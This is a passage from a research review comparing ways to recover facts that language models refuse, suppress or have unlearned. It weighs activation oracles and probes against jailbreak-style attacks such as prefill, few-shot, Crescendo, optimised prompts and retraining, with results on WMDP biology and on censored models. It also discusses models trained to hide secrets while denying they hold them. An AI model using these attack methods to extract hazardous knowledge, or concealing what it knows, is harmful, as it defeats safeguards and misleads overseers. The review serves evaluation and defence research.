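| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
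| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could not be right more than 5% of the time. Its higher accuracy is good evidence that oracles read something from activations. Nearly all the wrong written answers named none of the 20 words, and instead gave something like "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. As with the probes of Gekhman and colleagues, recognising an answer on a list is much easier than producing it, but it requires someone to supply the list.

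The game is easier in one way than recovering a refused fact. A model giving hints about the moon is using the word "moon" as it writes, so its activations should strongly represent it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-8B that give hints with stricter versions they trained to refuse attempts to extract the word. A standard oracle named the word 93% of the time from the hint-giving models' activations in the middle of a hint. It did worse on the strict models, which are the more relevant comparison for withheld knowledge, although the right word often still had a raised probability when the oracle failed to write it.

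### Traits that a model can't state

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on information that a model "can't or won't state when asked". They chose three facts about a text's author that could help a model predict the next word, but that developers probably don't train a chat model to report. These were a blogger's age group (901 posts, three groups), the period when a book was written (996 excerpts, three periods between 1700 and 1920) and the native language of someone writing in English (849 essays, nine languages). They removed documents that gave the answer away.

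They then asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 different wordings. In one condition it read the document, and in the other it read only the NLA's descriptions of its own activations, taken at four to eight random points in the document. With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read the descriptions. The 32 wordings are a reasonable guard against one badly phrased prompt causing the gap.

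So the describer drew out information that Qwen3-8B failed to report by itself, but it is less clear that this information was hidden in the activations in any strong sense. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone, so a good enough reader could find the clues in the text. Before the joint training, the describer had also studied descriptions of 100,000 documents, at five points in each, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a better reader than Qwen3-8B. It may have picked up Sonnet's habit of noticing what sort of person is writing. Sonnet's influence can't explain the whole result, though, because every score rose steeply during the first 100 rounds of joint training, when the reward came only from rebuilding Qwen's activations.

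A model also infers all three from a document in its prompt, whereas a withheld fact isn't in the prompt and has to come from the weights.

### Reading the answer or rebuilding the question

Suppose a model refuses to name the capital of Australia. An evaluator passes its activations to a second model, the oracle, and asks which city the user wants to know about. The oracle writes "Canberra". The first model may have retrieved the answer before refusing, and the oracle may have read it from the activations. But the activations also contain "capital" and "Australia" from the user's question, so the oracle could have recovered those words and filled in the city from its own weights. Researchers call this second route text inversion, and it would produce the same reply.

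*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tests how well the second route works. It studies a forerunner of the Activation Oracle that trains only on questions about a model's instructions. The test questions covered six kinds of public fact, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. The baseline was an untuned copy of the same model, given the text itself and no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the verbaliser and the baseline both averaged 0.64. With Ministral-8B, the verbaliser scored 0.61 and the baseline 0.68.

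A tie means that a high score on these questions, which earlier work had used as evidence for verbalisers, can't show that the verbaliser was reading the answer from the activations, though it may have been. To check that text inversion is feasible, the team also trained another model to rebuild the input text from the activations and had an ordinary model answer from the rebuilt text. On currencies this scored 0.82, against 0.79 for the verbaliser, though it did worse on some other kinds of fact.

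To separate the two routes, they needed facts that only the subject had, so they wrote biographies of invented people and trained the subject on them. Then they gave the verbaliser the subject's activations for a prompt about one of these people and asked for details such as a favourite food.

The verbaliser gave the right country of origin 72% of the time when people's details fitted the stereotypes associated with their names, but 3% of the time when the details were shuffled among the people. After the shuffle, its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the subject had learned. When the people and their details were both made up, it scored zero on all six kinds of detail.

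The reverse experiment counts even more against verbalisers. The team taught the invented biographies to the verbaliser but not to the subject. Given the subject's activations, the verbaliser still supplied the right detail between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the kind of detail. A verbaliser that reported only what was in the activations would have scored zero. Each kind of detail had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, but the verbaliser could only have learned the possible answers from its own training.

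In a 2026 case study of models that developers had censored on political topics, the oracle's own knowledge also dominated its answers. In a blog experiment from the same year, an oracle gave compliant answers from the activations of a small model that refuses. The author could not fully distinguish reading what the model knew from bypassing its refusal.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the biography test with oracles trained on their larger mix of data. They used 100 invented people with shuffled details and gave the subject model only a name. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model with no oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Each detail often belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing would succeed about 3% to 5% of the time. The 14% is therefore better than guessing, and it could not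 have come from the oracles' own knowledge, since they never saw the biographies.

The signal is also weak. The subjects answered open questions about the same people correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues point out in the oracle's defence that the subjects dropped to near chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that is easy to read from activations.

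### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva found with the guessing game that training an oracle on the activations of the model suspected of hiding something made it worse at reading that model, though an evaluator might reasonably expect such a specialist to do better. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a subject hiding a different word and 35% for one trained on a subject hiding the same word.

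The loss was specific to the word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" subject had trouble with "leaf" and did better on most other words. When a subject was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss the leaf and find the moon, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

Bersia and Gaintseva then found that a linear probe on a late layer of the failing oracle could still identify the subject's hidden word, so the oracle had the information but wasn't turning it into an answer. Switching off the oracle's additional weights in layers 18 to 23 partly restored the word. They don't establish why an oracle learns to do this. One plausible reason is that the hidden word affects the activations in every training example, whatever the question, so it never helps the oracle choose between answers and the oracle learns to discount it.

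The experiment covers one base model and five words, and the differences were much smaller for subjects trained to refuse. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention a fact is poor evidence that the subject lacks it, and the most natural way to improve the oracle could make that evidence weaker.

### Confidence and false details

A user who doesn't know the answer also needs a way to tell correct replies from incorrect ones. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer with little evidence, because they aren't trained to express doubt. Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" on nearly every trial and was right 22% of the time. Across the four oracles, stated confidence predicted correctness about as well as chance, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.53.

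Asking the same question many times works much better. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers and used the share that agreed as the measure of confidence, which gave an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.89. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples gave it. This threw away about four fifths of the trials in the guessing game, but 94% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 47% before filtering.

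Agreement doesn't show where an answer came from. An oracle whose own training included Australia's capital would write "Canberra" ten times out of ten, whatever the subject's activations contained. The filter works in the guessing game because the oracle's training gives it no information about the secret word.

Bauer and colleagues also tried to train text inversion out of the oracle. They had another model split the subject's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half alone but might be answerable from its activations. The resulting oracle gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, though it still invented them frequently.

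An NLA's description may identify an activation correctly but get the details wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft that examines one NLA, tests both the identification and the details. It uses the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into an activation, and the description whose activation is closer to the real one wins. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was the same description, rewritten by another model to make one claim false (for example, by changing "trademark" to "copyright"), the original won only 60.2% of the time.

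That figure is an average over only 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 points. It is about one and a half standard errors above chance, so it is compatible with no ability at all. The test also assumes that the NLA's original description was true. Still, there is good reason to expect a result near chance. The altered descriptions kept 96% to 98% of the original wording, and a reconstructor that responds smoothly to text will turn two nearly identical descriptions into nearly identical activations. Training does not require it to do otherwise. But the one word that differs can be the withheld fact itself, as when "The user wants the capital of Australia, which is Canberra" is changed to end in "Sydney".

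Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that successful rebuilding shows a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation represents. Bazzani and Mossing's training runs fit this view, since the NLAs kept getting better at rebuilding activations while their scores on the historical period of a book declined.

Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, with a language model as the judge. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout training mostly made them vaguer. The judge checked claims against the document and its likely continuations, and ignored those it couldn't check, such as claims about the model's inner state. It would usually ignore claims about facts that exist only in the weights for the same reason.

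### A fact that only the subject holds

The doubt about verbalisers would go away if one recovered a fact that the subject holds and the verbaliser demonstrably lacks. Oracles have done this for some of the secret words and shuffled biographies, so a verbaliser can pass on something that is neither in the prompt nor in its own weights. In both tests, however, the researchers put the information into the subject by training it intensively on a handful of facts, and they did not train it to refuse or unlearn ordinary knowledge.

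Refused and unlearned knowledge are harder to test because of how researchers build verbalisers. An oracle starts as a copy of the subject. If the subject knows a fact but refuses to state it, the oracle has the same fact in its own weights, and its tuning as an oracle may have weakened its tendency to refuse. With an unlearned subject, an oracle copied from the original model still has the hazardous knowledge, and an evaluator who can make one could ask the original model directly. An oracle copied from the unlearned model avoids this problem, but unlearning has scrambled its activations on the hazardous topic too.

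Invented facts would avoid the difficulty. A team could first make the oracle from an ordinary model, then teach that model the capitals of some imaginary countries. Once the model answers reliably, the team would train it to refuse those questions, or use RMU to unlearn the answers. Without activations, the oracle should score no better than guessing on the same questions. The team would then compare the oracle's answers on activations from this subject with its answers on activations from a twin that went through the same refusal training or unlearning but never learned the capitals. If the oracle named the capitals only for the subject that had learned them, the answers must have come through the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest a more natural source of such facts, events that happened after the verbaliser's training data ends and before the subject's does.

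Capitals, secret words and favourite foods are all short answers. An oracle asked for a soufflé recipe would probably have to write most of it itself. To attribute the answer to the subject model, researchers would need a recipe whose steps the oracle could not have worked out from general knowledge of cooking.

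## How much does internal access add to what prompting obtains?

Finding a withheld fact in a model's activations shows that the model still has it, but this helps a person only if they couldn't have got the fact by prompting the same model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that many evaluations of interpretability tools never check this. A gain credited to a tool may therefore come only from better prompting.

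A fair comparison uses the same model, questions and scoring for both methods, and puts as much work into the prompts as into the tool that uses internal access. It also needs a clear definition of prompting, which two kinds of attack complicate. The first kind needs more control over the model's input than a chat window allows, although anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control. Researchers generally call attacks of this kind black-box. The second kind produces a prompt that anyone could type, but finding it takes calculations on the model's internals. It is simplest to call these optimised prompts and count them separately.

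### Facts that censored models suppress

Some Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects or give false answers about them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the suppressed facts from two open models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

A language model wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, and the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately were kept, 10 for tuning the methods and 90 for testing them. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied reference facts for the test questions, and more than 1,500 remained after another model checked them. One question asks which symbols people in China use to remember the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and its reference facts include candles and the image of Tank Man.

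The team asked each question ten times with every method. The table gives the share of reference facts that the ten replies stated more often than they contradicted.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be honest | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Prefill attack | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Few-shot prompting | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Next-token completion | 85.1% | 60.9% |
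| Steering towards honesty | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 97.8% | 97.8% |

On the larger model, the two best prompting methods and the two methods that act on the model's internals score within one point of each other. The standard errors are above two points, so the table shows no clear advantage for changing the activations over prompting. When only a single reply counts, few-shot prompting obtains 72.3% of the facts, compared with 61.8% for steering and 44.9% for an ordinary question.

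The smaller model reveals much less in response to an ordinary question, and the methods' results differ more on it. Next-token completion beat steering by 21 points, and fine-tuning beat every other method. Casademunt and colleagues name few-shot prompting, next-token completion and honesty fine-tuning as the most reliable methods overall. Fine-tuning's place on that list depends on its results on the smaller model, since on the larger one it did no better than a prefill attack.

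The fine-tuning data was unrelated to the censored subjects, so it couldn't have taught the model the missing facts. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the replies more truthful, as did filling the prompt with replies to random questions. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that the strongest methods often work by disrupting the model's ability to hide things, and that the honesty of the examples matters less.

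No method eliminated all the falsehoods. When asked an ordinary question, Qwen3-32B contradicted 22.2% of the reference facts more often than it stated them. The lowest figure any method achieved was 7.5% for Qwen3-32B and 20.2% for the smaller model.

The comparison may be unfair to the removal of the refusal direction. When the team picked its questions, it scored a refusal as better than a false answer, which filled the test with questions that the models answer falsely. The models refused only 6% and 18% of the time. Casademunt and colleagues expect removing the direction to win easily on questions that the models always refuse, and questions about weapons are probably closer to that kind. The modified models also came from a third party that had lightly retrained them after the removal to repair the damage, so their scores reflect the retraining as well as the removal.

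The team then applied the two best prompting methods to three much larger open models. They left out methods that needed access to internals because the models were too big to run locally. The share of facts obtained from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 26.1% with ordinary questions to 86.7% with next-token completion and 92.0% with few-shot prompting. For MiniMax-M2.5 it rose from 41.3% to 91.7% and 87.4%, and for Qwen3.5-397B from 39.5% to 80.5% and 67.2%. After few-shot prompting, a tool working on DeepSeek-R1's activations could have added at most the remaining 8% of the facts.

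The same study compared reading with prompting on another task, telling the models' false replies from their true ones. The prompting method showed the model a reply as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. For the reading method, the team trained a linear probe on 306 pairs of examples that had nothing to do with China, in which a model was told to be truthful or deceptive. Averaging the accuracy on true and on false replies, so that guessing scores 50%, they got:

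| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the reply | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the reply | 91.8% | 96.3% |

The probe transferred to a subject it wasn't trained on, which is some evidence that the activations encode whether a censored reply is true. But asking the model worked as well or better. The probe's advantage is that it needs less compute, since the model doesn't have to write out a long judgement.

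### Planted secrets and hidden rules

Nobody outside the developer can be sure what a censored model learned. Researchers avoid this problem by planting the knowledge themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind gave hints about a secret word. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third inferred the user's gender from its training examples, tailored its advice to that gender, and claimed not to know it.

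A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. It was given the type of secret, one exchange with the audited model, and the output of one technique. When the exchange directly tried to make the model reveal its secret, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time with prefilling attacks. The logit lens helped less, as did sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more readable features. Almost nothing worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that very strongly suppressed that one English word.

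Their explanation for the weaker results of reading matters for refused knowledge generally. A model can decline a direct question without using the secret, so the activations in many of its refusals contain little for a tool to find. Reading worked better on ordinary requests, where the model has to use the secret to reply well, and the auditor's guesses then improved in most settings. Tool output from the untuned base model did not help, except with the encoded instruction, which the base model could partly decode. If a model refuses to name Australia's capital, reading its activations might therefore work better on a question about flights to Canberra than on the refusal.

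Reading activations looked much stronger in an earlier draft of the study. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the secret-word and gender models on a few hundred narrow examples, which biased the activations towards the secret in every conversation. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the advantage of reading shrank. Any test of a reading tool on planted knowledge could overstate the tool's performance for the same reason. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a person or a capable model might get the secrets out simply by talking to the models for longer.

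Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark, Pando, to find out when an interpretability tool can add anything. They trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide from ten listed attributes whether to buy a car, using a rule that depended on only one to four of them. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to explain a false rule that used none of the right attributes. Another language model was then given ten decisions, with or without the tool's output, and had to predict the rest.

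They also prove a limit on what a tool can contribute. Let $A_0$ be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach on new cases from the ten decisions and whatever explanation the model gives, and $A_1$ the highest it could reach with the tool's output as well. The gap between the two is limited:

$$A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

$I$ is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output adds about the decision once the predictor has everything else. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the tool can add at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. If the model's own explanation of its rule is already complete and true, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. These limits apply to a perfect predictor. A real one may gain more, because a tool can point it to something it overlooked in the transcript.

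When the models explained themselves truthfully, prompting matched or beat every tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients, which measure how much each attribute affects the output, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing (a method that maps the steps of a calculation) gave no reliable benefit. According to the team's analysis, these methods mostly reflected which attributes and values were in the input, whether or not the rule used them. Verbalisers have a similar weakness when they rebuild the question from the activations. An automated search through 78 further experiments found little that improved on gradients.

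A hidden rule in a model with two billion weights is quite different from a suppressed fact in a large model. But the rule was simple and the team knew exactly what to look for, so the small gains from internal access are not encouraging for harder cases.

### Unlearned facts

An unlearned model is a harder target for prompts, because there may be no refusal for a jailbreak to get around. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, introduce WMDP++, which scores unlearned models on the WMDP questions under three attacks. Enhanced GCG produces an optimised prompt, while DIA and Crescendo need only black-box access. The team tested RMU, NPO and three newer unlearning methods. SimNPO is a simplified NPO, ELM trains a model to answer like a novice, and OrthoGrad tries to keep unlearning from disturbing other knowledge. The biology scores were:

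| | Ordinary answer | Optimised prompt | Better black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** (69.1% before unlearning) | | | |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% |
| **Zephyr-7B** (65.9% before unlearning) | | | |
| RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 30.9% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
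| NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 33.5% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 29.6% |

The gap between the optimised prompt and the two black-box attacks is widest for OrthoGrad on Llama-3-8B, where the optimised prompt recovered most of the lost score and the black-box attacks recovered none. The exception is ELM on Zephyr-7B, where Crescendo did better than the optimised prompt, 54.1% to 49.3%. Diamant and colleagues conclude that the models are "relatively safe without full access", with some exceptions.

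That conclusion relies heavily on two black-box attacks designed to make models comply with harmful requests. The scoring used here ignores refusals, so an attack that overcomes refusal has little to add.

The failed attacks' biology scores are also suspicious, because 24.67% and 24.74% (314 and 315 right answers out of 1,273) appear more than a dozen times across different models, unlearning methods and prompts. The most likely explanation is that the models were giving the same letter to almost every question. If so, the long prompts had left the models unable to answer properly, and their scores aren't evidence of what a less disruptive prompt would have obtained.

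The benchmark's worst-case score is the best result from three attacks, so it can miss higher scores obtained in other ways. ELM on Zephyr-7B reached 55.8% when its prompt included solved examples from a school and college biology test, which is more than any of the three attacks achieved. Most of the other models did worse with the same kind of prompt. For SimNPO on Zephyr-7B, the worst-case score is even lower than the score for ordinary answers.

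RMU stands out in the table because even the optimised prompt recovered little. On Llama-3-8B this is partly because unlearning damaged the model. Its general-knowledge score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%, and its score on 100 safe expert questions that Diamant and colleagues wrote to be close to the forbidden material fell from 100% to 26%. The model may therefore have forgotten the hazardous facts, or it may just be unable to answer biology questions.

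Łucki and colleagues got 53.9% when they attacked a published copy of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU. Diamant and colleagues borrowed the attack, ran it on the same copy, and got 36.4%. Both teams used the same 1,273 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance in the questions can't explain the 17.5-point difference. Small differences in how the teams scored answers don't explain it either, since the models' ordinary scores differed by less than two points (29.9% and 31.7%).

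The remaining possible cause is the search for the prompt. It starts from a random point and can get stuck, and Diamant and colleagues say they ran it in two stages because the result is sensitive to the starting point. The sample of questions that guides the search may also have differed. Łucki and colleagues designed the attack to exploit RMU's particular weakness and argue that attacks have to be adapted to each defence, while Diamant and colleagues describe a single set of settings for all their models. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so any of them could be the cause.

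Whatever the reason, the lower score isn't evidence that the knowledge had gone. The same model scored 64.7%, about the same as before unlearning, when Łucki and colleagues removed directions from its activations. Diamant and colleagues do credit RMU with robust erasure, but on Llama-3-8B, where the optimised prompt reached 28.1%. Their claim also relies on a failed search for a prompt, and the model they tested had lost much of its general knowledge.

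### Using internals to predict what prompts can do

Because a failed prompt proves little, an evaluator might use internals to estimate how well a better prompt would work. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each model at eight stages of training, then added one published model for a total of 65. They tried five prompt attacks, some of them optimised, and six attacks that tampered with activations or weights.

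For the best version from each unlearning method, the strongest prompt attack raised the biology score by an average of 4.5 points, and the strongest tampering attack raised it by 34. The RMU model went from 26% to 34% with prompts and to 57% with tampering. The ELM model went from 24% to 38% with prompts and to 71%, the original model's score, with tampering. Only one method, TAR, kept its score below 40% under every attack, but its models could barely write fluent text.

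Retraining was the most effective form of tampering, and it took at most 16 steps on 128 or fewer examples. In most cases the examples were biology papers, some from the forget set, so part of the gain may be new learning, though this is very little training for a rise of 30 or 40 points.

The better of two kinds of retraining matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then contributed prompt attacks that most of the team had no access to, and retraining matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. An evaluator can therefore retrain a model to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, without thinking of every prompt. The estimate is very loose. For RMU, it would have been 57%, while the best prompt found reached 34%.

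Models vulnerable to milder tampering, such as small changes to activations or retraining on Wikipedia text, tended to be vulnerable to prompts too. A statistical model predicted the success of the strongest prompt attack from the results of other prompt attacks, and adding tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and true values from 0.77 to 0.83. Most of the 65 models are snapshots of the same eight training runs, so they are less varied than their number suggests, and Che and colleagues warn against taking their significance figures literally. A similar test on nine models trained to refuse found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of single-prompt jailbreaks, but this may only be because nine models are too few.

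For an evaluator, then, internal access is worth more as a safety margin than as a way of finding particular facts.

### Frontier models behind safeguards

All the comparisons so far concern models that anyone can download. The most capable models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, and their developers usually add safeguards, such as separate classifiers that screen requests and replies. For these models, a WMDP score after an attack is less informative than how long skilled people need to find a working jailbreak, how much of a topic it gives access to, and how soon the developer blocks it. None of the studies compared here measured these on a model with such safeguards.

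Two simple prompting methods undid most of the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 and two other large open models. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may be unusually weak, or that today's strongest models may not resist these methods in general. We can't infer much from either interpretation about a model with a classifier in front of it, because the classifier can block a request that the model itself would have answered.

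Before a model's release, even external auditors generally get only black-box access, as Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025. Outsiders can therefore prompt the model but can't test what access to its internals would add.

Staff inside the company could switch off the classifiers, or use a version of the model from before refusal training, and ask it directly. Probing or steering the refusing version would be a slower way to get the same information. Reading activations might still help them check whether a model is concealing an ability during a test.

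### Dividing the gain

Łucki and colleagues' results allow the most direct comparison between kinds of access, because they applied every method to the same three versions of Zephyr-7B. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each method's biology score and the optimised prompt's. The prompt scored 53.9% on the RMU model, 46.0% on the NPO model and 49.0% on the model trained to refuse.

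| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with the logit lens | −22.1 | −7.4 | −0.8 |
| Removing directions from activations | +10.8 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | +0.1 | −5.6 | +1.4 |
| Retraining on ten general biology texts | +7.7 | +6.7 | +8.0 |

Reading activations did not beat prompting in any column. It matched prompting only on the refusing model, where the lens was used to choose among four supplied letters. Other comparisons gave similar results. Probes did no better than asking the censored models to judge their own replies. The lens did worse than prefill attacks on planted secrets and gave no reliable gain in Pando. The only clear gain from internal access came from gradients, which added 3 to 5 points when a model wouldn't explain itself.

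Changing the activations was more useful, but only on the RMU model, where it beat the optimised prompt by a wide margin. RMU unlearns by distorting activations, so its effect is easy to undo by changing them. On the NPO model and the refusing model, the differences are too small to mean much, and on the larger censored model, steering only tied with few-shot prompting.

Retraining gave the most consistent gain. It beat the optimised prompt on all three versions of Zephyr-7B, was the strongest attack in Che and colleagues' tests, and was far ahead on the smaller censored model. Prompting did better only on the larger censored model. Retraining needs the most access but makes the least use of interpretability, because it doesn't require understanding the model's activations.

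The gain from internal access depends most on whether an optimised prompt counts as prompting or as internal access. If it counts as prompting, internal access adds at most about 11 points on Łucki and colleagues' models, and often nothing. If it counts as internal access, the gain is 35 points on the OrthoGrad version of Llama-3-8B, where black-box attacks failed. Counting it as internal access better reflects an attacker's situation, because finding the prompt required a copy of the model's weights and, for the attack that both studies used, a copy of the original model as well.

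## What would leave nothing in the model to read?

The best control for any claim to have recovered unlearned knowledge is a model that never had it. Such a model is expensive because someone has to train it from scratch on text that leaves the subject out. A few teams have done this, and others have looked for cheaper ways to get the same result.

### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They left the data unfiltered for one model, and for the others they first removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons.

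The filter starts with a list of key terms, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Software searches every training document for these terms and keeps the roughly 92% that contain fewer than two. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, can then judge the rest by meaning. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the word search flags, which was 8.42% of the main training documents. The "weak" filter does the same for most of the data but uses the classifier on the high-quality text used at the end of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

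Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the filter catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it removes is harmless (44% precision). If those rates held across the whole training set, about 75,000 relevant documents in every 100 million would still get through. A filtered model is therefore nearly, but probably not completely, ignorant of the subject.

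O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions. The filtered models scored at chance on a version of the test without displayed answer options. On the ordinary four-option version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a later-stage method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on the hazardous subject. The team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

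Circuit breaking scores at least as well as filtering on the test, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it and left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The team also trained the models on the forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with later-stage safeguards. Łucki and colleagues needed only a handful of documents to restore most of an RMU model's score. A model of similar size that has to learn the subject from the papers needs far more text, so the speed of relearning is a reasonable test of whether knowledge was hidden or missing.

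Another result suggests that a higher score may not mean recovered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues optimised changes to the models' activations on 32 held-out questions. These changes were "surprisingly effective" on four-option questions, even against the filtered models, but failed when the models couldn't see the options. The team suspects that the changes triggered general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Some of the gains reported for unlearned models could have the same cause. This is less likely for Łucki and colleagues' RMU result, because they did not optimise their changes to produce right answers and the score stopped at the original model's level. But they had no filtered version of Zephyr-7B for comparison.

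O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, and they note that little research has examined how deep and shallow ignorance differ inside a network. Running a lens or a probe on a filtered model and its unfiltered twin would be a useful experiment that takes little compute. A score would have to exceed the tool's score on the filtered model to count as evidence of recovered knowledge.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone puts in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood further training together with text supplied in the prompt. Filtering seems to work better for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, than for general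 behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful replies than models trained with it.

### Networks small enough to inspect

In a large model, researchers can only infer from behaviour whether a fact is gone. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks, whose stored knowledge they could see in the weights. Each network learned a logical formula made of clauses, such as "(rain and wind) or (snow and ice)". Certain neurons develop large weights on exactly the variables in one clause, so a person can find that clause in the table of weights.

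The team used three methods to make networks forget one clause while still recognising the others. Gradient ascent trains the network against the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to be better at the clause and subtracts the resulting change from the original's weights. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first using only data without the clause. The team then retrained each network for up to 60 passes through the data and recorded when it again recognised 80% of the cases that satisfied the forgotten clause.

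| Method | Retrained on the forgotten clause | Retrained on other clauses only | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 passes | 37 passes; 54% of runs never recovered | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 passes | 14 passes; 17% never recovered | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 passes | Never recovered | 0.989–1.013 |

The distance is zero if the weights that encode the clause point in the same direction as before unlearning, and one if they point in an unrelated direction. Gradient ascent and task vectors inhibited the knowledge without removing it. They left the clause's pattern almost unchanged and altered the network just enough to stop it responding.

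The middle column is striking because the retraining data contained no examples of the forgotten clause. Kodama and colleagues considered whether retraining might change the weights at random until the clause happened to work again, or might reverse the unlearning. They found that 96% to 100% of the weights' movement during retraining lay along the line between the unlearned and original networks, which favours reversal. Reversal may also explain why training the RMU version of Llama-3 on primary-school maths could restore its biology score, but a two-layer network is very different from a language model, and the team did not test RMU.

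A large distance for the distilled network doesn't by itself prove that the clause is gone, because a new network could store the same clause in different neurons and also have a distance near one. The retraining results are better evidence that the clause was removed. The distilled network took more than twice as long as the gradient-ascent network to relearn the clause, never recovered it from other clauses, and didn't reach the threshold even when the forgotten clause was mixed into the full original data.

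### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found the same thing in language models. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. When the team trained both on Korean text, the bilingual model still learned Korean much faster. A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

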